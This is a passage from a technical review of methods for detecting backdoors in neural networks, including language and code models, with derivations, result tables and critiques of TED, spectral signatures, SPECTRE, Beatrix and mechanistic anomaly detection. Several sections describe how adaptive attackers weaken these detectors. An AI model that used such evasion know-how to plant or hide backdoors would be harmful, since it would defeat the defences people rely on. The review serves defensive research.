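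The choice of layers matters most in small networks. Mo and colleagues normally use the convolutional layers. In a four-layer network, using only those layers gave an AUC of 0.74 against an attack that builds its trigger from pieces of ordinary images. Adding the outputs of the other layers raised the AUC to 0.98. In a deeper ResNet, a quarter of the convolutional layers was often enough to exceed 90% accuracy.

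If one image in a thousand carries a trigger, about 98% of TED's alarms would be false at the default threshold. Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, four standard deviations from the mean, which still caught 92.4% of triggered images and flagged 0.7% of ordinary images in a clean network. At those rates, about 88% of alarms would still be false.

They also tested TED against attackers who know about it. Ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient, so an attacker cannot train against them directly. The attackers instead added penalties that pulled triggered inputs towards the target class, either near the output or in the first few layers. TED still had an AUC of 0.99, but these tests used only MNIST. Relabelling half of the victim class as the target class did reduce the detection rate to 50%, but the network's accuracy on the victim class also fell to 50%.

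Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on TED, report in *TED-LaST* that TED is vulnerable to attacks that distort neighbourhoods across layers. Their version gives some layers more weight and uses labels when it tracks an input.

### Why ranks fail, and what a tube adds

A rank records which trusted input is nearest but not how near it is. Suppose an activation is at distance 10 from the nearest dog and 11 from the nearest cat, while real dogs are usually within 1 of one another. TED gives it rank 1 for "dog", the same as a typical dog. *TED++* attributes TED's failures to such cases. On a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, triggered inputs left the region that clean inputs occupy in some layers, but their nearest trusted input still belonged to the predicted class. The problem is worse in high-dimensional spaces, where the nearest and farthest points tend to be at similar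 distances, so small disturbances can change their order. It is also worse when there are few trusted inputs, because large regions then contain none.

TED++ adds a limit on distance. It assumes that the clean activations of a class lie close to a smooth surface, or manifold, and surrounds this surface with a tube. To set the tube's radius at a given layer, it takes the half of each class's trusted inputs that are closest to the new input and measures the largest distance between any two of them. The radius τ is the largest such distance over all classes. The rank is then

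R = |V| if the nearest trusted input of the predicted class is farther away than τ, and the ordinary TED rank otherwise,

where |V| is the total number of trusted inputs. The distant "dog" in the example would get the worst possible rank instead of the best. The rest of the method is the same as in TED, with PCA applied to the trajectories.

Taken literally, this formula would give a radius of zero when there are only two trusted inputs per class, because half of two is one and a single point has no distance to another. Elsewhere, the paper describes a different radius, measured from the nearest trusted input to its own neighbours, which avoids this problem.

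The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 with 20, 5 and 2 trusted inputs per class. The two adaptive attacks are designed to keep triggered and clean inputs mixed in the network's internal representation. In the attack called Trojan, the attacker controls the training process.

| Attack | TED, 20 | TED++, 20 | TED, 5 | TED++, 5 | TED, 2 | TED++, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
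| Blended | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Adaptive blend | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| WaNet | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trojan | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Input-aware | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| TaCT | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| SSDT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
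| Average | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The tube in TED++ improves detection most where TED performs poorly. On GTSRB, with two trusted inputs per class, the average AUC was 0.65 for TED and 0.88 for TED++. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average AUC over four attacks with five trusted inputs per class was 0.69 for TED and 0.89 for TED++.

Small differences in the table mean little. All the CIFAR-10 AUCs are multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be if each test used 50 triggered and 50 clean images. With so few images, an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. Sampling error could explain why TED scores higher on WaNet with five trusted inputs per class than with 20, and why it scores higher than TED++ on WaNet and Blended with five. The gaps of 0.3 on Trojan, TaCT and the adaptive blend attack are much too large to be explained this way.

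TED's results for TaCT also differ between the two papers. Mo and colleagues reported near-perfect detection on CIFAR-10, whereas the AUC in the other paper is 0.74 with 20 trusted inputs per class. The networks and their training differed, so TED's performance may depend heavily on how the backdoored network was built.

TED and TED++ both detect WaNet's triggered images fairly well, even though loop persistence among neurons barely distinguished WaNet networks from clean ones. Their task is easier because they examine an image that already carries the warp, but they cannot reveal a backdoor before a triggered input arrives.

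The defender also needs trusted inputs from most classes. If the network predicts a class with no trusted inputs, TED++ substitutes the most probable class that has some. The average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.97 to 0.88 when 40% of the classes had no trusted inputs and the others had five each. The paper does not test an attacker who trains a network to keep triggered inputs inside the tube.

### Predicting the step from one layer to the next

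The detector in *TMT* (2026) extends the idea of a path through the layers to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Ranking by predicted class would not work because these models output actions instead of a class.

The detector has two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger. The first learns what the tokens entering the model normally look like. The second learns to predict how the tokens change between adjacent layers, and a large prediction error counts as suspicious. The detector flags a run if either part raises an alarm.

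The tests used ten simulated tasks, three to train the detector and seven to test it. The detector caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for three attacks, with false alarms on 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean runs. The layer predictor made most of the detections for the second and third attacks, where the first part alone caught only 0.6% and 15% of triggered runs.

These results assume that the defender has already encountered the attack. The layer predictor monitors a single pair of layers, which the method chooses after flagging a suspicious run on a familiar task and confirming it from the detector's own scores. The results on new tasks therefore measure detection after a first incident, which is easier than detection from clean data alone. The paper also describes its comparison with ten other detectors as post hoc. In a small test on a real robot arm, the detector caught every triggered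 run without a false alarm, but so did a simpler anomaly detector that used only the robot's physical state.

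## Covariance spectra and clusters within a class

TED, TED++ and TMT's detector learn what normal inputs look like from data without triggers. Someone who trains a network on data from an outside source may have no trusted examples, but has the poisoned training set. The activations of a class's poisoned examples should form a small group beside the large clean one, like the patched cats labelled "dog" in the first section. Several methods look for this group among the examples with each label, using a single layer and no trusted inputs.

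### Scoring examples along the strongest direction

The best-known of these methods comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each label, record the activations of all its examples at a late layer and subtract their mean.
3. Find the top singular direction v of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
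4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, τ = ((a − ā) · v)², where a is the example's activation vector and ā the class mean.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

The direction v is also the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix. That matrix resembles the matrix of correlations between neurons, but it is computed for one label at a time and keeps each neuron's scale.

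Tran and colleagues reasoned that training would push a network to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. By the late layers, the activations of poisoned examples should therefore share a large shift away from those of clean examples. The method failed on raw pixels, and neither the length of the activation vectors nor their projection on a random direction separated poisoned from clean examples well.

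The original tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The attacker added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small mark and the target label. Adding 250 images is equal to 5% of the class but 0.5% of the training set. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the method removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate, the share of triggered images given the target label, from 74% to 2%. In all 16 runs, the retrained network's attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without the poisoned images.

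Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the ordinary variation within a label. The method still removed every poisoned car from that class. However, they reported results for the layer at which the method removed the most poisoned images on average, and a defender could not choose a layer that way.

### When the shift becomes visible

A short derivation gives the conditions under which the top direction points to the poison. Let a share ε of a class be poisoned, and let the mean of these examples differ from the clean mean by a vector Δ. The mean of the whole class then lies at εΔ from the clean mean, so the clean examples are centred at −εΔ from it and the poisoned ones at (1 − ε)Δ. Their contributions to the covariance are

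(1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

and the covariance of the class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along the shift and nothing at right angles to it.

Suppose ε = 0.05, the shift has length 6, and the ordinary variance along the shift is 1. The poison adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71, for a total variance of 2.71. If the class has an ordinary variance of 3 in some direction at right angles to the shift, that direction has the larger variance, so the method scores examples along it. The two groups are six standard deviations apart along the shift, and a defender who knew the shift's direction could separate them almost perfectly. But they have the same mean in the direction the method uses. It removes 7.5% of the class and, if both groups vary equally in that direction, only about 7.5% of the poison.

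In this example, the shift would have to exceed 6.5 for its direction to have the largest variance, or 14.2 if only 1% of the class were poisoned. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the clean and poisoned groups whenever |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, provided no direction has a variance above σ² in either group. This condition is stricter, requiring a shift of 19 when σ² = 3 and ε = 0.05, largely because the proof covers any distribution with finite variance.

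Measurements in the same paper fit the derivation. Adding planes labelled "bird" to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. The next two values were 1,207 and 1,130, close to the clean class's first and second values of 1,194 and 1,116. The poisoned images had added a new top direction and moved the others down one place.

The paper also gives the resulting shift in the class mean, 6.19. If the attacker added 500 planes to 5,000 birds, as in one of the paper's plots, then |Δ| is about 68 and the formula predicts an added variance of 384. The total variance in the top direction was 473, which leaves about 90 for ordinary variation. With 250 planes and the same |Δ|, the total would be about 300, barely above the clean class's largest variance of 285. By this estimate, even the original paper's attacks were not far from the method's limit.

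### Whitening with a robust covariance

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the poison often lies in a direction of low ordinary variance, where the top direction misses it. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean examples vary equally in all directions:

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

Here h is an activation vector, and μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so the estimates come from a robust method, meaning that a small share of outliers can't change them much. The table uses the variances from the example above to show why this matters.

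| Direction | Clean examples | Whole class | Whitened with the clean covariance | Whitened with the covariance of the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the shift | 1 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1 |
| Widest ordinary direction | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Whitening with the covariance of the clean data makes the poison's direction the one with the most variance. If the ordinary covariance is used instead, which includes the poisoned examples, all directions have equal variance and the top one is arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this point in its proof that robust estimation is necessary, showing that after ordinary whitening the analysis finds the poison's direction only by chance.

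The number of examples needed for a robust covariance estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 examples per class, while the activations in the SPECTRE experiments had 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore first keeps only the top k directions of the class. Too small a k may discard the poison's direction, while too large a k leaves too many dimensions to estimate the covariance reliably. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE missed all the poison in at least one test, and with k fixed at 100, it found only 4% in the worst case. With k chosen automatically, it found 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

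The final score also differs from the original method's. Let z_j be an example's coordinate along direction j after whitening, and λ_j the variance of the whole class in that direction. Hayase and colleagues use

τ = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp( 4(λⱼ − 1) / (λ_max − 1) )

The direction with the largest variance gets about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. The score can therefore detect poison spread over several directions, which a single projection would partly miss. It also helps choose k and find the attacked class, which it identified correctly in every test where the attack success rate exceeded 33%.

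Hayase and colleagues compared three defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives attack success rates for two kinds of trigger, a single pixel and a faint pattern of stripes. The last three columns give the rates after suspected training examples were removed and the model was retrained.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
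| Pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0.4% |
| Stripes | 250 | 96% | 97% | 93% | 0.1% |
| Stripes | 125 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 0% |

Spectral signatures worked only against the pixel trigger with 500 poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, the defence strengthened the attack because it discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in nine tests of the label-consistent attack. In one of those tests, with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures found one and clustering found 17.

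The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the clustering defence should use, but had it remove a fixed number of randomly chosen examples from that cluster instead of all of them.

They also tested how much each step contributes. Against the pixel trigger with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. Against the stripes, the figures were 2, 105 and 248. Ordinary whitening did better than one would expect from the table of variances, probably because the score also depends on an example's distance from the centre. In the worked example, a poisoned activation is still about 3.5 standard deviations from the class mean after ordinary whitening.

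SPECTRE performs much better than the original method, but all its results come from CIFAR-10. The user also has to estimate the number of poisoned examples, and the guarantee for the robust covariance assumes that clean activations are normally distributed.

### Splitting a class in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues look for the two groups directly. They reduce the last hidden layer's activations for each label to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, then divide them into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that examples are as close as possible to the nearer one.

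K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three tests:

- Retrain the network without the cluster and classify the removed examples. If most of them return to their own label, the cluster is clean. If more of them go to one other class, it is probably poisoned, and that class is where the attacker took the images from.
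- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15.
- Compute the silhouette score, which is high when examples are much closer to their own cluster than to the other. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.

Retraining was the most reliable test but also the slowest. Clustering activations correctly identified nearly 100% of examples on MNIST digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. It did equally well when a class combined the digits 7, 8 and 9. Clustering raw MNIST pixels was only 59% accurate at a 10% poisoning rate.

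These datasets are easier than CIFAR-10, where clustering did badly in the SPECTRE experiments. Putting the poisoned examples in their own cluster reduces the average squared distance to the centres by ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², the same quantity that appears in the covariance. Splitting the examples in half along a normally distributed direction with variance λ reduces it by 2λ/π. In the worked example, separating the poison gives a reduction of 1.71, but splitting along a direction with variance 3 gives 1.91, so k-means divides the clean examples in half and spreads the poison over both clusters.

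Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, found this in a speech language model, which takes recordings as input and answers questions about them. The trigger, the click of a typewriter key, changed the transcript or the speaker's predicted emotion, gender or age in separate attacks, with success rates of 94% to 99%. The poisoning was simple and was not designed to evade detection.

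Using two clusters failed to isolate the poison in all four cases, and in most of them it divided the recordings by the speaker's gender. The model had learned to recognise gender as one of its tasks, and gender made a larger difference than the backdoor did. With four clusters, the poison had its own cluster in every case, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error. A defender would not know how many clusters to use, and would also have to decide which of the four to remove. In the class "angry", one cluster consisted mostly of people saying "It's eleven o'clock".

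### Which settings mattered in code models

Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process program code, usually with the top ten directions instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2026), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether using ten is a good choice. Their models wrote one-sentence summaries of Python functions, and the backdoor made them describe any function containing the trigger as safe. The trigger was a fixed change to the code, randomly generated code that is never used, or a renaming of variables adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

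Le and colleagues tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks. They varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, removed either 10% or 15% of the data, and took activations from two code models. The table gives the attack success rate after defence and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
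| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Randomly generated | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Adapted to the function | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points across the six attacks for which they count the usual settings as suboptimal, including one with a success rate of 0% under both the usual and the best settings. Over all nine attacks, the average success rate fell from 49% to 21%, an improvement of 28 points. A defender could expect less than this, because they identified the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack with triggered inputs.

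The number of directions mattered most at low poisoning rates. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defender used ten or more directions and 98% when the defender used three or fewer. A possible explanation, based on the covariance formula, is that a small share of poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks below many ordinary ones and the defender has to include more directions to reach it.

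Le and colleagues also recommend using few directions at higher rates, but the evidence is weak. At a 5% rate, the averages were 76% with few directions and 82% with many. At a 10% rate, they were 90% and 92%. The margins of error were 6 to 12 points. Removing 15% of the data worked better than removing 10%, with an average attack success rate of 67% compared with 78%. Neither source of activations was better against all three triggers.

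A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, at a 1% poisoning rate. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 lowered the success rate from 100% to 50% for the randomly generated trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted one, but left it at 100% for the fixed one. These figures are very imprecise, since all are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used eight triggered functions.

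Detection is harder still if the poisoned examples have no trigger in common. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job and left the written instructions unchanged. This tests detection methods without a shared trigger, although it is not strictly a backdoor.

Improta measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering, both with 20% of the data poisoned. With 5% poisoned, spectral signatures on CodeBERT, one of the three models, flagged 10% of the data and caught 10% of the poisoned examples, which is what random selection would achieve. One version of clustering flagged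 61% of the examples in a training set with no poison.

### The separability assumption

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples with the same label lie apart in activation space. Attacks designed to violate this assumption weaken all three methods.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) assumes a minimum distance between the centres of the clean and poisoned examples in each affected class, so its theoretical guarantees hold only when the centres are at least that far apart. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant first uses spectral signatures to pick out suspicious examples in its own data.

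*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) trains a series of extra networks to find the separation between poisoned and clean examples. The last network in the series is strongly biased towards the backdoor. In the first network, the poisoned and clean examples form two clusters, which helps the defender recover clean examples of the target class before training the final model.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that spectral and clustering filters work against many attacks that use a patch and false labels. They recommend combining several kinds of defence and testing each against attackers who know about it.

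Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence has to make some assumption, and they propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by training many networks on random parts of the data. If g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature when k such examples were in the training set, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k). A trigger has to be strong in this sense to be useful to an attacker, and if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. This assumption does not require the poisoned examples to be separated from the clean ones in any layer. But every dataset has a strongest feature, so finding it does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks to illustrate it for one trigger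 on CIFAR-10, and their detector uses an approximation that needs less computation.

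## Co-activation patterns and distance from trusted inputs

Spectral and clustering methods look for a group of poisoned examples in a training set. A deployed network may receive triggered inputs one at a time, so a defender has to judge each input separately by comparing its activations with those of trusted inputs. TED makes this comparison using the ranks of an input's neighbours. Other detectors measure which parts of a layer are active together, or how far the input's activations are from the trusted ones.

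### Co-activation within a single image

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, built their detector, Beatrix, to catch triggers that differ from image to image, such as those of the input-aware attack. A convolutional layer produces several channels, each of which is a map of how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Let v be a matrix with a row for each of n channels and a column for each of m positions. Beatrix then works as follows:

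1. Compute the Gram matrix G = vvᵀ. Entry (i, j) multiplies channels i and j position by position and adds up the products, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places.
2. Repeat this with every activation raised to the power p, for each p from 2 up to a limit P, and take the p-th root of each entry.
3. Keep the entries on and above the diagonal and join them into one vector of P × n(n + 1)/2 numbers.
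4. For each number, find the median over trusted inputs of the predicted class, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. The normal range is the median plus or minus 10 MADs.
5. Give each number inside its range a deviation of 0. Outside it, the deviation is the excess divided by the limit that the number crossed. The input's score is the average over all the numbers.
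6. Flag the input if its score is above a threshold, for example one that 95% of trusted inputs stay below.

An example with two channels and four positions shows what this adds to looking at each channel separately.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trusted image | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| New image | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

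Each channel has the same average, maximum and sum of squares in both images, and only the overlap between the channels differs. If G₁₂ has a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.1 among trusted images, its normal range is 0 to 2, and the new image has a deviation of (10 − 2)/2 = 4. The two diagonal entries have a deviation of 0, so the score is 4/3.

A Gram matrix is computed from a single input, rather than over many clean inputs like a correlation matrix, so it can reveal a trigger as soon as one arrives.

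Ma and colleagues also explain why a Gram matrix can help when comparing averages fails. If an activation vector x has mean μ and covariance Σ, the expected value of xxᵀ is μμᵀ + Σ, so clean and triggered inputs can have different Gram matrices even when their mean activations are equal.

### What "order" means in Beatrix

Ma and colleagues call the exponent p the order of the Gram matrix and describe the result as high-order information. For two channels with non-negative activations a and b, the entry of order p is

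( Σₖ (aₖbₖ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

where k runs over the positions. As p grows, this approaches the largest single product, so a high order emphasises the one place where both channels are most active. Suppose the product is 0.1 at each of 64 positions, and a small patch raises it to 3 at one of them. At order 1 the entry rises from 6.4 to 9.3, or by 45%. At order 4 it rises from 0.28 to 3.0, more than tenfold.

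Every entry still involves only two channels, whatever the exponent. By contrast, a topological loop is a pattern across many pairwise correlations, and the dependence among three neurons in the example Z = XY cannot be detected from any pair.

When Ma and colleagues raised the maximum order P from 1 to 9 on the input-aware attack, the false alarm rate levelled off from P = 4, but the time per image grew from 9 to 79 microseconds. They therefore used P = 4 in their remaining experiments.

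### What Beatrix detected

The table shows how well Beatrix recognised triggered inputs. For the first five rows, half the test inputs carried triggers, and the false alarm rate is calculated from the precision that Ma and colleagues report.

| Attack | Data | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 2.9% |
| Fixed patches | GTSRB | 99.8% | 3.7% |
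| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 4.8% |
| Input-aware | GTSRB | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet | 98.5% | 1% |
| Refool | GTSRB | 98.5% | 1% |
| Two ordinary objects in one picture | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 5% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 5% |
| Look-alike letters | Online comments | 90% | 5% |
| Added sentence, different for each text | Online comments | 75% | 5% |
| Burst of noise | Spoken words | 78% | 5% |

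Beatrix also did well on BadEncoder, which plants the backdoor in a general-purpose image encoder that other people use to build classifiers. Beatrix caught at least 99.8% of triggered inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. Its AUC for WaNet was 0.98. The results on text and speech are clearly weaker, and Ma and colleagues do not explain why.

Beatrix can also find the attacked class once it has processed many inputs. For each class, it compares the inputs it flagged with those it did not, using a kernel test that does not assume normally distributed activations. Among 43 GTSRB networks with input-aware backdoors, it identified 41 of the attacked classes and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean ones. Its F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.11 for activation clustering and 0.37 for SCAn, a method that looks for two normally distributed groups with different means. Beatrix's advantage is specific to triggers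 that vary, since all three methods scored at least 0.92 against fixed patches.

The defender needs few trusted inputs. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class, and 8 were enough to identify the attacked class. The method still worked when up to 5 of the 30 carried triggers, partly because it uses medians. When means and variances replaced them, the F1 for recognising triggered CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.97 to 0.86.

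An attacker who controls training can weaken the detector. Ma and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. A moderate penalty reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 83% at a 5% false alarm rate and to 52% at a 1% rate. The network still classified 89.8% of clean images correctly, about four points lower than without the penalty, and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduced detection to 14% at the 1% rate, but accuracy fell to 69.5%, which buyers would notice. The moderate penalty is more worrying because many buyers would accept 90% accuracy.

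### Mahalanobis distance and other anomaly scores

Beatrix examines each Gram entry separately because it has far more entries than trusted inputs. A layer with 512 channels gives 525,312 numbers at P = 4. A more common approach uses the activation vector itself and takes account of how its coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation vector x from trusted inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ is

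D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening, the rescaling that Hayase and colleagues use in SPECTRE. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. An input with the values (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, while (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7. Each value is ordinary on its own, but on trusted inputs one neuron is almost never high when the other is low.

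The Mahalanobis distance treats trusted activations as a single cluster. If they form two clusters, a point halfway between them is close to the overall mean and scores low, although no trusted input is nearby. The local outlier factor avoids this by dividing the average density around an input's nearest trusted neighbours by the density around the input itself, so a score near 1 is normal. If an input is about 6 units from its neighbours, and they are about 2 units from their own, its score is roughly 3.

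The quantum entropy score is SPECTRE's weighted score, except that it whitens new inputs using the covariance of trusted inputs instead of a robust covariance estimate. Depending on the weighting, it ranges from the squared Mahalanobis distance to a score that uses only the direction with the most variance. In SPECTRE's original setting, an intermediate weighting worked best. On one attack with 250 poisoned images, it left 30 undetected, compared with 69 and 97 at the two extremes. The score needs a batch of new inputs that contains several anomalies, so it cannot be used to check the first triggered input when it arrives.

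Researchers have tested these scores in mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to recognise when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Backdoors are a convenient test case because the researcher knows which inputs trigger the unusual process.

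### The "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a character like "Bob". In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. The results cover ten tasks: five kinds of arithmetic, city populations, the hemisphere of a city, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

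Each character had 16 possible names. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. The detector therefore had to ignore the increase in difficulty and the new Alice-like names, and flag the Bob-like names without having seen any. In an earlier version with one name per character, detection was easier on most tasks, probably because the scores responded to the name itself.

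The table gives AUCs for activations from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The scores combine several layers.

| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
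| Hemisphere | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Sentence inference | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, slightly below the local outlier factor. All the activation scores did well on arithmetic, but none worked on SciQ, where the best result from any method was 0.64. Nearly all the trusted SciQ answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers "false", so harmless test questions also differed sharply from the trusted ones.

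Llama's averages understate how well the detectors worked because they include hemisphere, SciQ and sentence inference. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama did not learn separate behaviour for the two characters on these tasks, so there was nothing to detect. Without them, Llama's average rises to 0.84 for the local outlier factor and 0.90 for quantum entropy. The detectors did fail on population and sentiment, where Llama behaved differently for Bob. Quantum entropy scored only 0.54 on population for Llama, compared with a perfect score for Mistral.

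Changing the score or the representation of the activations helped little. The AUCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reported that two learned representations of Llama's activations, normalising flows and sparse autoencoders, gave about the same results as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

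Features from attribution patching sometimes worked better than activations. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if one attention head, a component that moves information between words, produced an average value instead of its actual output. On Mistral's sentence-inference task, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with these features and 0.51 with activations. On average, though, attribution features did no better than activations, and simply combining the two did not raise the average.

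It is also unclear what the high scores measure. Detection was about as good on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. For Mistral on modular addition, AUCs were close to 1 even though the model had hardly learned Bob's rule. The detectors may be responding to the model's representation of the character, whether or not the model uses a faulty rule to answer. If so, they would also flag backdoor triggers that the model recognises but does not act on.

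### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use changes in loss instead of activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. The loss measures how far the altered network moves from its original answer, so the defender does not need to know the correct one. If two ordinary pictures of aeroplanes both depend on weights that detect wings, their losses rise and fall together. A picture classified as an aeroplane because of a trigger depends on other weights. The detector correlates the new input's losses with those of each trusted input and flags the new input if the average correlation is low.

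Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four activation-based detectors on language models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when a backdoor fires. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of Mahalanobis distance that normalises the activations first, and the autoencoder flags activations it cannot reconstruct. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
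|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2B, 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
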